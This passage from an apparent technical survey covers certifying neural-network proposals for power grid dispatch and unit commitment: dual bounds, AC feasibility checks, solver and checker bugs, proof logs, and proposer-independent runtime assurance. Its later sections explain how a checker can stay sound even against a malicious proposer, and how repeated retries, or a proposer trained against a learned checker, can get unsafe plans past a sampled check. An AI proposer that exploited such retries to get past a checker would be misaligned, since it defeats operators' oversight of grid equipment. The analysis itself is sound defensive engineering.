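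| 2,869 buses | Average gap | 109 | 333 | 1,673 |
| 2,869 buses | Excess over 1% | 50 | 388 | 1,799 |
| 9,241 buses | Average gap | 82 | 707 | 959 |
| 9,241 buses | Excess over 1% | 64 | 925 | 1,113 |

Training the networks towards a 1% tolerance helped at tolerances of 1% and above but hurt at tighter ones. On the smallest grid, it almost eliminated the speedup at 0.5%, because most plans then needed the solver. The guarantee held throughout, so an operator who later tightens the tolerance risks losing only speed, until someone retrains the networks.

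These speedups matter less for live dispatch than their size suggests. On the largest grid, the solver took 711 seconds for all 240,000 cases, assuming perfect parallelism across 24 processors. That is about 0.07 seconds of processor time per case, already fast enough for a problem that arises every five minutes. Klamkin and colleagues designed the method for planning studies and risk simulations that solve huge batches, and it is useful for those. The speedups also compare a modern graphics processor with ordinary processors.

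*Loop-OPF* (Chehade and Zhu, 2026) builds the optimality conditions into the neural network. Each layer performs one step of a standard optimization method that updates outputs and prices together, and training changes only the step sizes. The grid's limits and connections enter as data, so the same model can handle a line outage that was not in its training data. If the steps converge on a DC problem, the result is feasible and optimal regardless of how training went, but a program with a deadline may have to stop before they converge. Because the method also produces prices, a checker could still compute a certified gap for whatever dispatch the method returns.

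### Bounds when units can be switched off

The accepted plan of 99 MW and 51 MW is within 0.89% of the optimum only among plans that leave C off. With C available, the cheapest plan costs $4,300, and the accepted plan costs 5.3% more. A certificate for unit commitment has to cover plans with C on as well as plans with C off.

No single price can do this well. If C is allowed to start, it would run at a price λ only if 60 MW of output earned more than its start cost, so the bound falls by a further max(0, 60(λ − 30) − 800). The best price is then $43.33, which gives a bound of $4,166.67, the same as the linear relaxation. Even the optimal plan has a certified gap of 3.2% against that bound, so a checker with a 1% rule would reject it.

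Splitting the problem into two cases, unit C off and unit C on, removes the gap and gives each case its own price. A price of $50 proves the $4,500 bound with C off, and a price of $30 proves the $4,300 bound with C on. The complete certificate is the split and the two prices.

Branch-and-bound produces certificates of this kind, and a solver that stops early reports the lowest bound among the cases still open. A learned method that avoids the full search does not produce this bound. Fritz and colleagues also solved the full problem to obtain it for their tests, which took a minute on average and more than 15 minutes in the hardest case.

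Their results also show that passing a feasibility check is weak evidence of low cost. When they reused the cheapest workable schedule from similar past cases, they found a feasible schedule in every test case, with an average gap of 5.4%. The worst gap was 90%, so that schedule cost about ten times the bound, yet a checker that tested only feasibility would have accepted it.

One way to get a usable bound is to let the solver keep improving it and accept the proposal once the gap is small enough. *Learning to Solve Two-Stage Stochastic Unit Commitment Problems with Quality Guarantees* does something similar, stopping at a gap of 0.1%. It excludes its learned cost estimate from the bound, because an estimate that was too high could raise the bound above the true optimum and lead the program to certify a poor plan.

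### Feasibility under AC physics

Under the DC model, the generators' outputs determine every line flow through a single matrix multiplication. Under AC physics, the checker also needs the size and phase angle of the voltage at every bus. It uses these to compute the power flowing from each bus into the lines, then compares this with generation minus demand at that bus. The difference is the **residual**, which is zero at every bus in a physically possible state.

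The specification has to allow a small tolerance. *Accurate Linear Cutting-Plane Relaxations for ACOPF* (2023) constructs a two-bus network whose data are ordinary fractions but whose only two feasible states involve irrational numbers. A computer that stores numbers as decimals or fractions cannot represent either state exactly.

The residuals depend on what the neural network predicts. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) compares two designs on grids of 57 to 793 buses. The first predicts the generators' outputs and voltages, and a conventional power flow program then solves the physical equations for the rest, without optimizing anything. When that program converges, power balances at every bus. This design ran 40 to 140 times faster than the full optimization. The second design predicts the voltage at every bus and computes everything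 else with simple algebra. It ran 6,780 to 60,397 times faster than the full optimization, but its predictions leave residuals. Following earlier work, the paper treats a system-wide imbalance of up to 1% as acceptable, but it also reports the error at each bus, because a surplus in one place can cancel a shortage in another. A checker should therefore test the largest residual rather than the total.

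A plan that balances power can still violate operating limits. *A hard-constrained NN learning framework for rapidly restoring AC-OPF from DC-OPF* (Chen, Knueven and Jones, 2026) trains a neural network to correct a DC solution so that it works under AC physics. A final optimization then finds a nearby low-cost plan that satisfies every AC constraint. On a 9,241-bus grid, this procedure produced feasible plans but was only 1.6 times faster than solving the AC problem from scratch. Replacing the final optimization with a power flow program raised the speedup to 40 times, but the plans then exceeded some generators' reactive power limits.

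Chen and colleagues report an average violation of about 0.0002 in the field's standard units, but that average covers some 28,000 quantities, most of them well within their limits. The largest violation in each case averaged 0.66, or 66 megavars of reactive power. Chen and colleagues consider the faster version suitable where an operator can tolerate such violations to some degree. An operator who accepts them has changed the specification and should write down the new limits so that the checker can enforce them.

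The power flow program may also fail to converge. Liu and colleagues calculate their AC results only from cases that converged, so their average violations exclude the others. A checker in operation can't exclude these cases and should reject a proposal when the power flow fails. Rejections are likely to cluster when the grid is under strain. On a 118-bus AC grid, the best-ranked neural network's error in predicting generator output rose from 0.3% under ordinary conditions to 87% under heavy, congested load. Feasibility in those conditions came mainly from the correction steps applied afterwards.

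Some methods restore feasibility without a full optimization. *Real-Time Neural Distributed Energy Resources Dispatch with Feasibility Guarantees* (2026) uses a simple rule to find a point safely inside the limits. If the neural network's proposal breaks a limit, the program repeatedly halves the interval between the proposal and the safe point, and keeps the feasible point it finds closest to the proposal. This guarantees a feasible answer whatever the network proposes, as long as the safe point really is safe, but it doesn't guarantee anything about the answer's cost.

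Ajeyemi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Pursue AC Optimal Power Flow Solutions with Feasibility Guarantees*, prove only a bound on how far a plan can break the rules. Their neural network imitates one step of a method that gradually improves a plan while steering it away from voltage and current limits. Each step uses measurements or power flow calculations. They tested the method on a local distribution grid with 93 nodes. An operator can tighten the limits in the calculation by the proven amount so that the real limits hold, and the program can stop at any time. But such a bound assumes that the network imitates the original step closely enough, so an engineer who retrains the network must confirm this again.

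Giraud and colleagues instead prove bounds on a trained network's violations before anyone uses it, for every demand between 60% and 100% of the nominal level. Testing on 5,000 samples had missed the worst cases. For the design that uses a power flow program, penalizing worst-case violations during training cut the proven bound on generator output violations by at least 55%. The bound on generator voltage violations fell to at most 10% of nominal voltage, which is still large because normal voltage limits are usually only 5% to 10% either side of nominal. For this design, the proof also leaves out line flows and the voltages at other buses, because the verification software cannot handle the power flow program's repeated calculations. Checking each answer as it arrives covers all of these quantities, regardless of how large the network's violations might be on other inputs.

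### Cost bounds and infeasibility under AC physics

A standard AC solver can show at most that its plan is a local optimum, and Chehade and Zhu claim only local optimality when they extend their method to AC problems. The 0.07% cost gap that Chen and colleagues report for their optimized plans is also measured against a local solver's answer, not a proven bound.

Proving that a plan is globally optimal takes much longer. *Data-Boosted Optimization for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) compares a local solver with spatial branching, which divides the range of possible voltages into smaller regions and bounds the cost in each. On a small grid, the local solver found essentially the best plan in less than a second but could not prove it was optimal. Spatial branching supplied the proof but took far longer. Using past data to narrow the voltage ranges made spatial branching up to 288 times faster,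 but the narrowed ranges may exclude the true optimum, so the proof covers only the narrowed problem.

A cheaper way to get a bound is to relax the physics. Take two connected buses with voltages v₁ and v₂ and a phase difference θ, and define

w₁ = v₁², w₂ = v₂², c = v₁v₂ cos θ, s = v₁v₂ sin θ

The power flows are linear in these quantities, and any real state satisfies w₁w₂ = c² + s². Jabr's relaxation replaces the equals sign with ≥, which makes the problem convex but admits states that no real pair of voltages can produce, such as w₁ = w₂ = 1, c = 0.9 and s = 0. Every real state is still allowed, so the lowest relaxed cost is a true lower bound. The relaxed solution is often unusable as a plan, as *Inexact Convex Relaxations for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2019) explains.

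A checker can therefore combine a plan that has passed the AC residual and limit tests with dual prices from the relaxation. *PGLearn* (2025), a toolkit for training and testing learned methods, supplies dual solutions with the plans so that researchers can validate predictions this way.

The prices must satisfy the dual constraints exactly, because nearly satisfying them can produce a false bound. In *Activate the Dual Cones*, Rafiei and Chevalier (2026) added a small number to some denominators to avoid dividing by zero. The resulting prices slightly violated the dual constraints, and as the added number grew, the supposed lower bound rose above the relaxation's true optimum. They fixed this with a final step that recalculates the affected prices without the added number, sets the near-zero ones to zero, and then evaluates a formula that gives a valid bound for any prices repaired this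 way.

On a 1,354-bus grid, the repair took less than a millisecond. Before that, one solver took 16 seconds to find prices, and its bound matched the relaxation's optimum. Another solver hit its iteration limit after more than 80 minutes, and its repaired prices gave a bound that was valid but 18% too low. A mature commercial solver solved the relaxation in about 3 seconds, so the method does not yet save time overall. But the repair is fast enough to apply to every set of prices that a neural network proposes.

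Whether such a bound is tight enough depends on the grid. *Scalable Global Optimization for AC-OPF via Quadratic Convex Relaxation and Branch-and-Bound* (2025) narrows the gap between local solutions and relaxed bounds by branching, which again lengthens running times. *Alternating Methods for Large-Scale AC Optimal Power Flow with Unit Commitment* (2025) instead simplifies a problem that combines AC physics with on/off decisions to get a bound in reasonable time. It solves each time period separately, drops the ramping limits and start-up costs, lets units be partly on, and relaxes the physics. Each change makes the problem easier, so the bound stays valid but becomes looser.

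Relaxations can also prove that no AC plan exists. A local solver's failure to find a feasible plan doesn't prove this, because the solver may have searched in the wrong place. *PowerModels.jl* (2017), which describes a software framework for comparing power flow models, notes that an infeasible relaxation does prove it, because any AC plan would also satisfy the relaxed rules. A feasible relaxation doesn't show that an AC plan exists, so the checker needs an "unresolved" verdict for cases where the relaxation has a solution but nobody has found an AC plan. Reporting such a case as infeasible could lead an operator to disconnect customers unnecessarily.

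One such proof can rule out many proposals at once. *Efficient Creation of Datasets for Data-Driven Power System Applications* (2019) starts from a point that breaks the relaxed rules and finds the nearest point that satisfies them. Every feasible plan then lies on the far side of a flat boundary that passes through this nearest point, at right angles to the line joining the two points. The method was designed to avoid wasting effort on impossible cases when building training data, but a checker could store these boundaries and use each to reject later proposals with a single weighted sum, as long as the grid and its demand have not changed.

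## Deciding how far to trust the solver's own answer

A checker that compares a proposal against a lower bound usually gets that bound from a solver, and usually falls back on the same solver's plan if it rejects the proposal. A faulty solver can therefore cause the checker to accept an expensive proposal or replace a good one with a worse plan.

A solver reports a plan as optimal when it has finished its search and, by its own arithmetic, the optimality gap is below the tolerance. Szeider (2026), in *VIPR Certificate Construction from Black-Box ILP Solvers*, points out that commercial solvers such as Gurobi and CPLEX do not guarantee that their results are correct. Calling a plan "certified" means more if a second program that shares no code with the solver has confirmed that the plan is optimal.

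### How a tolerance can let a wrong answer through

Nearly all solvers use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps about 16 significant digits of each number and rounds off the rest. Adding 1 to 10^16 gives 10^16 again, so subtracting 10^16 then leaves 0 instead of 1. Because small errors of this kind build up, a solver that demanded exact equality between output and demand would reject good plans. Solvers accept small violations instead. The open-source solver SCIP treats a constraint a·x ≤ b as satisfied if

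(a·x − b) / max(1, |b|, |a·x|) < δ

as Hoen, Kamp and Gleixner (2024), in *MIP-DD*, explain. With δ = 10^-6, a plan for 150 MW could fall short by up to 150 watts, which no operator would notice.

On/off choices have a tolerance too. A solver might count any value within 0.00001 of zero as "off", which can cause serious errors when a constraint contains a large constant. In the three-generator system, the rule that unit C produces nothing when off is c ≤ 60z, where c is C's output and z is 1 if C is on and 0 if it is off. Suppose a modeller instead writes c ≤ 10,000,000z and limits c to 60 MW in a separate constraint. The two versions are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but in floating-point arithmetic the solver can set z to 0.000005, which counts as off but allows C to produce 50 MW and adds only $0.004 in start cost. The solver then reports a $3,500 plan in which A produces 100 MW and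 C produces 50 MW while switched off. The cheapest feasible plan costs $4,300. With the original constant of 60, the same value of z would have allowed C only 0.0003 MW.

Rounding z to zero and recomputing the outputs only partly fixes the problem. The resulting plan uses A and B and is feasible, but it costs $4,500, and the solver has already stopped searching for a better one.

Hoen and colleagues found a similar fault in SCIP. One constraint was −20,000,007x ≤ −1.198, where x had to be 0 or 1, so only x = 1 was allowed. SCIP divided both sides by the large coefficient and got x ≥ 0.00000006. Because this bound was below the tolerance, SCIP dropped the constraint as redundant and could then choose x = 0. The developers have since fixed the fault.

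Large penalty constants cause a different problem by making a percentage gap tolerance too loose. Many grid models allow an overload at a very high penalty so that the solver can always return a plan. Suppose every plan includes an overload that adds $5 million in penalties. A gap tolerance of 0.1% of total cost then permits $5,000 of waste, more than the full cost of the $4,300 plan. The operator can avoid this by setting the tolerance in dollars.

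### What is known about solver errors

Programming mistakes can cause larger errors than rounding does. On one public test problem, with some non-default options switched on, SCIP reported a solution with an objective value of 23,706 as optimal. The true optimum was 11,460, and a feasibility check would not have caught the error. Hoen and colleagues traced it to a routine that adds constraints to speed up the search. The routine is valid only if no solution has a lower objective value than the point it is given, but another routine was passing it points that did not meet this condition.

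SCIP has over a million lines of code, and its release reports for versions 8.0.1 to 8.1.1 list 51 fixed bugs in this part of the solver. SCIP's record is unusually easy to study because its code and fixes are public, so the count is little evidence of whether commercial solvers are better or worse. Other kinds of solver have similar faults. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) found that clasp, a solver for logic programs, could report a false optimum in its default configuration, although it found the better answer with a different setting.

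Such errors are rare on well-behaved problems. In *Analyzing the numerical correctness of branch-and-bound decisions for mixed-integer programming*, Hoen and Gleixner (2024) used exact arithmetic to check each of SCIP's decisions to accept a solution or discard part of the search, on 57 easy problems and 50 chosen for numerical difficulty. In the vast majority of cases, every decision was correct. When errors occurred, they usually affected fewer than ten decisions.

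That result is reassuring about rounding during the search itself. However, Hoen and Gleixner had configured SCIP to run a plain branch-and-bound search after only simple preparatory steps. Both SCIP faults above arose in the more elaborate code around the search, one in a routine that adds constraints and the other in **presolve**, the stage that simplifies a problem before the search begins.

### Rechecking the plan and the bound

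The easiest protection is to recheck each plan with a separate program. The program reads the original data, rounds the on/off values to exactly 0 or 1, and recomputes every constraint in physical units. In the example above, it would find that C is off but producing 50 MW, and would reject the plan.

The people who write the checker should work from the written specification, not from the solver's model. *VERAS* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that scheduled operations in a hospital with one shared robotic instrument. The agent's scheduling program left out the rule that two operating rooms could not use the instrument at once. The agent had also written the checks, which left out the same rule, so an impossible schedule passed. Human programmers can make the same mistake if they copy constraints from the model into the checker.

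A recheck of the lower bound starts from the solver's dual prices, which also contain rounding errors. In the small system with C off, the lowest possible cost is $4,500. If the solver returns a price of $50 for demand and $29.9999 for A's upper limit, instead of the correct $30 for that limit, the bound is 150 × 50 − 100 × 29.9999 = $4,500.01. This is one cent above the lowest possible cost, so it isn't a valid lower bound.

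Hoen and Gleixner describe the standard repair, called safe bounding. The checker calculates exactly how far the prices are from satisfying each dual equation, then removes the error by adjusting the price on the corresponding variable's upper or lower limit. Here it raises the price on A's limit by $0.0001, and the bound falls to a valid $4,500. The repair lowers the bound by the size of the error times the limit, so it needs finite, preferably tight limits, which generators have. If the variable had no limit, the bound would fall to minus infinity.

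*Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that checking prices, or a proof of infeasibility, takes time proportional to the number of nonzero entries in the constraints and the length of the fractions. The check is therefore practical even for a large grid, but a tight bound for unit commitment also requires checking the branches of the search.

### Exact solving

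Solving the problem exactly removes rounding errors from the search. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025) introduced a mode that reads the data as exact fractions and applies no tolerances. To save time, it still does much of the work in floating-point arithmetic, but rounds each result in the direction that keeps the bound valid. It calls a slower exact solver when this fails, and at selected points in the search. Before accepting a plan, it fixes the on/off values at whole numbers and solves exactly for the rest. It would compute a cost of $4,500 for the false $3,500 plan and keep searching.

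The SCIP team compared the exact mode with ordinary SCIP on MIPLIB 2017, a standard collection of hard problems, with a two-hour time limit. Of the 350 runs that at least one setting finished, ordinary SCIP finished 342 and the exact mode finished 161. The exact mode took about ten times as long on average, although the factor varies widely between problems. Much of the slowdown occurs because the exact mode doesn't yet support some of ordinary SCIP's features. It took about three to four times as long as ordinary SCIP restricted to the same features.

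An exact solver can still contain programming mistakes, so on its own it shrinks the trusted base only a little.

### Logs that another program can replay

A solver can also log the reasoning behind its answer so that a separate program can check it. *Verifying Integer Programming Results* (2016) introduced VIPR, a format for such logs. Each line states a new constraint and how it follows from earlier ones. The designers kept the rules simple so that people who know little about solvers could write their own checkers. A line may take a weighted sum of earlier constraints, round a limit when only whole numbers are possible, introduce an assumption, or combine two cases that cover every possibility.

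For the three-generator system, the log would contain the $4,300 plan, followed by the steps of the earlier certificate. Those steps are to derive the $4,500 bound assuming that C is off, derive the $4,300 bound assuming that C is on, and then combine the two cases.

The checker only does arithmetic on these lines and never searches for a plan. SCIP's exact mode can write such logs, and its developers report that writing and checking them takes no longer than solving the problem.

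Szeider found a way to produce proof logs for Gurobi, whose code is closed. A separate program gets Gurobi's best solution, then runs its own branch-and-bound search to prove that nothing is better. At each step it takes Gurobi's dual values (the multipliers on the constraints), converts them to fractions and repairs them. It needs no access to Gurobi's internal workings, because a wrong dual value cannot produce a valid proof of a false bound. On 223 MIPLIB problems with a one-hour limit, this method certified 21 and SCIP's exact mode certified 33. Only seven problems were in both groups, so together they certified 47. The largest log was 4.8 GB.

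SCIP's logs begin after presolve, so they don't cover errors made in that step. If presolve wrongly removes the cheapest plan, the log can still correctly prove that another plan is optimal for the presolved problem. SCIP separately records that the final plan is feasible in the original problem, but this doesn't rule out a cheaper one. Logs that involve cutting planes, which are constraints added to tighten the bound, also need further processing before a checker can read them, according to SCIP's *How to use the numerically exact solving mode*.

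One recent tool might help close the presolve gap. Bai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RPX*, check whether a rewritten problem has the same optimal cost as the original. A certificate must show how to turn any feasible solution of either problem into a feasible solution of the other that costs no more. A restriction that rules out the cheapest plan would therefore fail. They tested the tool on 240 problems that an AI agent had rewritten, the largest with 27.3 million nonzero entries. The median check took 0.312 seconds, and 95% took no more than 10.1 seconds. These times exclude the time needed to produce the certificates. Presolve also rewrites the problem, so the same test could apply to it, but a solver would first have to produce a suitable certificate.

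### Who checks the checker

Checkers have bugs too. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Verifying MILP Certificates* (2023) gives forged logs that viprchk, the standard VIPR checker, accepts. One log is for a problem with no solution and contains none, yet viprchk prints that it successfully checked a solution. Philipp found comparable faults in three checkers for logic solvers. One, drat-trim, accepted a false proof because it read −010 as −8 due to the leading zero.

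A formally verified checker comes with a machine-checked proof that it accepts only valid logs. One for VIPR was built with CakeML, a verified programming system. Users of such a checker must still trust some of what it relies on, and Philipp's list for a similar set of verified checkers includes the proof assistant, the compilers, the code that reads the input, and the specification itself.

A proof can be valid for the wrong problem, so the code that reads the input matters. Philipp describes a solver, Sundance, that ignored some of the commands in its input file and then produced a correct proof about the problem that remained. A verified checker accepted the proof. The checker therefore has to read the operator's original problem itself and confirm that the proof is about it.

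### GPU solvers and looser accuracy

Conventional methods for solving linear programs repeatedly factorize large matrices, which is hard to spread across the thousands of small processors in a graphics processor (GPU). A newer family of methods, based on an algorithm called PDLP, suits GPUs better because it mostly multiplies matrices by vectors. These methods improve the plan and the prices together over many steps, each of which needs little computation. *H-PDLP* (Lu and Tang, 2026) lists versions with GPU support in Gurobi, HiGHS, COPT, FICO Xpress and NVIDIA's cuOpt.

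These methods approach the answer gradually, and users often stop them early. *Accelerating a Linear Programming Algorithm on AMD GPUs* (2025) tested one on a large dispatch problem with line-failure limits, mostly using a tolerance of 10^-4. This is less strict than it sounds because the tolerance applies to all the constraints together. *D-PDLP* (2026) defines the test as the square root of the sum of the squared violations, divided by one plus the same measure of the constraint limits.

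Suppose a grid has 10,000 line limits of 500 MW each. The Euclidean norm of the limits is 500 × √10,000 = 50,000 MW, so a relative tolerance of 10^-4 allows violations with a norm of 5 MW, all of which could fall on one line. With a million such limits, the allowance grows to 50 MW, which would overload a single line by 10%. Tightening the tolerance to 10^-8 would reduce that 50 MW to 0.005 MW. A strict absolute tolerance may not help, because *cuPDLPx* (2025) reports that Gurobi's version accepts a plan that meets either the absolute or the relative tolerance.

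An independent recheck therefore has more to do after a GPU solve. It has to test each line limit separately, in megawatts, and send any plan that fails to a repair step. It also has to apply safe bounding, because the prices are only as accurate as the plan. Lu and Tang say that detecting infeasibility reliably is still a practical challenge for existing GPU solvers of this type. If the solver reports that no feasible plan exists, the checker should treat the result as unresolved unless it comes with weights that prove the contradiction.

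The repair can be done by crossover, which moves the approximate answer to a nearby corner of the feasible region, where a conventional solver can finish solving the problem. Sharadga, Du and Mohammadi (2026), in *Rapid Concurrent GPU-CPU Solvers for Scalable Unit Commitment in Large Power Grids*, used it on a 6,049-bus system with millions of variables. They ran a GPU method and a conventional method side by side and kept the result of whichever finished first. With default settings, the GPU method finished first in 33 of 45 cases. With a more aggressive presolve, the conventional method finished first in all 45, and the longest run fell from 42.12 minutes to 5.77. For this system, then, most of the speed came from the presolve stage, which SCIP's logs leave out.

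### Trusted bases from largest to smallest

The table ranks the options by how much must be correct for the operator to rely on both the plan and its claimed gap. Every option also depends on the input data and the grid model.

| Evidence | What must be correct | Practical before a market deadline? |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary solver's own report | The whole solver, including its tolerances | Yes |
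| An exact solver's own report | The whole solver, but without rounding errors | Not for large unit commitment problems |
| An ordinary solver's report, with the plan rechecked | The recheck for feasibility, and the whole solver for the gap | Yes |
| A log replayed by an ordinary checker | The checker, and presolve if it was used | Only for small problems |
| A plan and prices rechecked with safe bounding | A short program that uses exact arithmetic | Yes for linear dispatch, but the bound is loose for unit commitment |
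| A log replayed by a formally verified checker | The proof assistant, compiler, input reader and specification, and presolve if it was used | Only for small problems |

For linear dispatch, an operator can recheck both the plan and the bound every five minutes. For day-ahead unit commitment, where the solver has only 10 to 15 minutes, rechecking the plan is easy but independently proving a tight gap is hard. The longest run by Sharadga and colleagues would take almost an hour if exact solving slowed it tenfold, and an exact solver might not be able to handle a problem that large. Until exact methods improve, the operator has to trust the solver's gap on the day. Replaying smaller past cases overnight can still reveal solver faults before they affect another schedule.

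## Making the guarantee hold whatever the learned part proposes

However an operator checks the solver, the neural network stays out of the trusted base only if the guarantee is **proposer-independent**, meaning that it holds whatever the proposer outputs. The safety argument then covers only the checker, the fallback and their inputs, so engineers do not have to repeat it each time they retrain the network.

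They could instead try to prove that the network never makes a serious mistake, or estimate from past cases how often it does. Either way, the result applies only to that network, so they would have to start again after retraining it.

### Verifying the network instead

Testing a network on more samples makes finding a bad prediction more likely, but it can't rule out a worse one (IEEE Power & Energy Magazine, 2022). *Learning Optimal Power Flow* (Venzke, Qu and colleagues, 2020) introduced a way to compute the worst case. In a common type of network, each neuron outputs max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. If a yes/no variable for each neuron records whether z is positive, the whole network can be written as linear constraints. A solver can then search every demand in a given range for the one at which the network's plan breaks a limit by the most, or exceeds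 the optimal cost by the most.

The worst cases that Venzke and colleagues computed were up to ten times larger than those they found by sampling. The computed worst cases lay at the edges of the range of demand used for training, so training the network on a wider range than would occur in use made them smaller.

The yes/no variables slow the search, as they do in unit commitment. *E-Globe* (2026), which presents a newer verification method, notes that the problem is NP-complete for networks of this type, so no known method is fast on every large case, as is also true of AC optimal power flow.

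Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies*, simplified the search for the worst cost. The search maximizes the cost of the network's plan minus the lowest possible cost, and finding the lowest possible cost is itself an optimization problem. They let the solver subtract the cost of any feasible plan instead. The answer is the same because maximizing the difference makes the solver choose the cheapest feasible plan.

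They tested this on DC optimal power flow. On a 118-bus grid, with overall demand varying by up to 20% and each load by a further 5%, the solver took about a minute and found a worst-case gap of $69,109. A faster search for bad inputs had found a gap of only $6,049. On a 300-bus grid, the solver took almost three hours when overall demand could vary by 5%, and did not finish within six hours at 10%. On a 1,354-bus grid, it did not finish even with overall demand fixed. With demand varying by 20% on that grid, the worst gap it found was about $0.58 million, but it could prove only that the gap was at most $236 million. Klamkin and colleagues cite this study for the contrast mentioned earlier between average gaps under 1% and worst-case gaps above 100%.

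Later work extended verification to AC physics, though mostly on small grids. *Physics-informed machine learning with optimization-based guarantees*, by Jalving, Eydenberg and colleagues, verified networks for grids of 14 and 118 buses. For DC problems, *Quantifying the Worst-Case Projection Error in DC-OPF Proxy Neural Networks* found the exact worst-case error for 3 and 14 buses, but at 37 buses a gap of 55% remained between the worst error found and the proven limit.

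Giraud and colleagues went furthest, with AC networks for up to 793 buses. The table shows how far generator outputs could exceed their limits on that largest grid, converted to megawatts:

| What the network predicts | Training | Worst in 5,000 tests | Proven limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator outputs and voltages | Ordinary | 0 MW | 3,886 MW |
| Generator outputs and voltages | With worst-case penalties | 0 MW | 411 MW |
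| Voltage at every bus | Ordinary | 75 MW | 382,000 MW |
| Voltage at every bus | With worst-case penalties | 76 MW | 466 MW |

The true worst case lies between the last two columns. The 382,000 MW figure is about 29 times the grid's total demand, so it mainly reflects loose approximations and a search that ran out of time after five minutes. Even the lowest limit in the table, 411 MW, is too high to justify using the network unchecked. Giraud and colleagues point out that software can cut generator outputs back to their limits, but it can't do this for voltages and line flows, which follow from the physics.

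A proof also covers only one version of the network, so each retrained version needs a new proof. Training the voltage network for the 793-bus grid with worst-case penalties took 28 hours. The dispatch networks of Klamkin and colleagues took 70 minutes to train for a 9,241-bus grid. An operator could use them as soon as they are trained, because the program checks the gap of every plan as it arrives.

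Klamkin and colleagues also argue that verification is too pessimistic as a test for adoption, because it would rule out a network that is nearly always excellent. Checking each plan lets the operator use that network and reject its bad plans. Verification could still reduce the need for a fallback. If an engineer proved that every plan for the expected range of demand was feasible and within the cost tolerance, all of those plans would pass the check. But the limits proven so far for large grids are far too loose for that.

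### When the guarantee separates from the proposer

In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) work out what a guarantee requires to hold whatever the learned part proposes. In their model, a system makes a series of decisions, and the checker computes a set of allowed actions for each one. If the proposed action is in the set, the system carries it out. Otherwise, it uses the fallback.

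They call an action **viable** if it keeps the system within its rules and leaves the fallback able to take over afterwards. On a grid, a viable action can require more than feasibility in the current hour. Suppose unit C in the three-generator system is off and cannot start in time. Demand is 150 MW now and will be 190 MW in the next hour, and unit B can raise its output by at most 30 MW per hour. The cheapest plan for this hour is 100 MW from A and 50 MW from B. An hour later, B can reach only 80 MW, so the two units together fall 10 MW short and no feasible plan exists. Running A at 90 MW and B at 60 MW costs $300 more now but avoids the shortage. A checker that tests one hour at a time would accept the cheaper plan.

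The guarantee rests on three conditions:

1. The allowed set contains no action that isn't viable.
2. The proposer has no other route to the equipment.
3. The fallback is safe to use at any point, provided the allowed sets were sound up to then.

The central step of the proof is short. Suppose the system carries out a proposal that isn't viable. The proposer has no other route, so that proposal must have been in the allowed set, and the set was unsound. Now suppose that the allowed set does contain an action that isn't viable. The theorem covers every possible proposer, including one that knows the allowed set and the true state of the system, and that proposer can choose the bad action. Therefore

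highest probability, over all proposers, of carrying out a bad proposal = probability that the allowed set contains a bad action

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the proposer. Over T decisions, the probability of breaking the rules is at most

α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T + η

where α_t is an upper limit on the probability that the allowed set is unsound at decision t, and η is an upper limit on the probability that the design argument fails, for example because the fallback is less safe than its designers believed. The bound still holds if someone replaces the proposer partway through, even with a malicious one.

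Small risks add up quickly in this formula. Real-time dispatch every five minutes requires 288 decisions a day. If each allowed set has a 0.1% chance of being unsound, the bound for one day is 28.8% plus η. Over four days, the bound exceeds 100% and gives no information.

Wan and colleagues prove that sound allowed sets are necessary to stop every possible proposer from getting a non-viable action carried out. They note that such sets are not strictly necessary for safety, because an action that nobody can show to be viable may turn out to be harmless. The theorem also assumes a single checker on the route to the equipment. If one learned system proposes generator outputs and another proposes which lines to switch off, each with its own checker, each proposal may be safe on its own while the two together overload a line. A checker would have to test them jointly.

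### Why retries defeat a statistical check

Checking every possible line failure takes time, so a designer might test each plan against a random sample. Suppose a plan would overload some line after 3% of the possible failures. A random sample of 100 failures would miss all of these about 5% of the time, since 0.97^100 is about 0.048. That error rate might seem tolerable for a single proposal.

But a learned proposer can easily try again. If every plan it submits is bad in this way and the checker draws a new sample each time, the probability that at least one of k plans passes is

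1 − 0.95^k

This is 40% for ten tries and 92% for fifty. Repeated tries have this effect even when the proposer isn't malicious, as when a language model revises its plan after each refusal or a program generates fifty candidates and uses the best one that passes.

These figures assume that the checker's errors are independent. If it makes the same error on every plan or on none, the risk stays at 5%. If its errors never coincide, the risk of accepting a bad plan is 50% after ten tries and 100% after twenty. A designer can allow for all these cases by fixing the number of tries in advance and dividing the acceptable risk among them. To keep the total at 5% over ten tries, each test may miss at most 0.5% of bad plans, which in this example takes about 174 sampled failures instead of 100. This limit covers only one decision, and the risks of later decisions still add up.

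A deterministic check against every failure avoids the problem. It rejects every bad plan, such as one that overloads a line, each time someone submits it, so repeated tries don't increase the chance of accepting a bad plan.

A checker that always gives the same verdict on the same plan is not enough for a guarantee. A second neural network used as the checker may be repeatable and still accept some bad plans, and a proposer that tries enough plans may find them. Training the proposer to pass that network's check would amount to a very large number of retries.

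Wan and colleagues recommend confining statistics to the estimate of the system's state. The checker starts from a range that very probably contains the true state, and deterministically allows only actions that are viable for every state in the range. The terms α₁ to α_T then drop out of the bound. What remains is η plus the probability that the true state ever leaves the estimated range. (If the measurements cannot distinguish two states that need different decisions, no checker can be both reliable and useful.)

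The range must cover all the uncertain quantities together. If a checker uses a separate 95% range for demand at each of 13 buses, and the errors are independent, all 13 values fall within their ranges only 51% of the time. For normally distributed errors, widening each range from 1.96 to 2.89 standard deviations raises that to at least 95%.

Statistical guarantees about the proposer's own accuracy have a similar weakness. Conformal prediction, for example, uses past cases to set an error margin that will cover a chosen share of new cases drawn in the same way. *Tightening optimality gap with confidence through conformal prediction* (2025) applies it to optimality gaps. The margin can help with planning, but it allows some errors and doesn't identify which cases they will affect. Wan and colleagues note that calibrating on one system's behaviour does not by itself extend the guarantee to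 other proposers.

### Applying the conditions to each kind of proposal

When the learned part proposes a complete plan, the checker should test every constraint as well as the cost. The program by Klamkin and colleagues tests only the gap, because its repair step is supposed to make every plan feasible. They assume that a feasible plan always exists. If none exists, the gap test can accept an infeasible plan.

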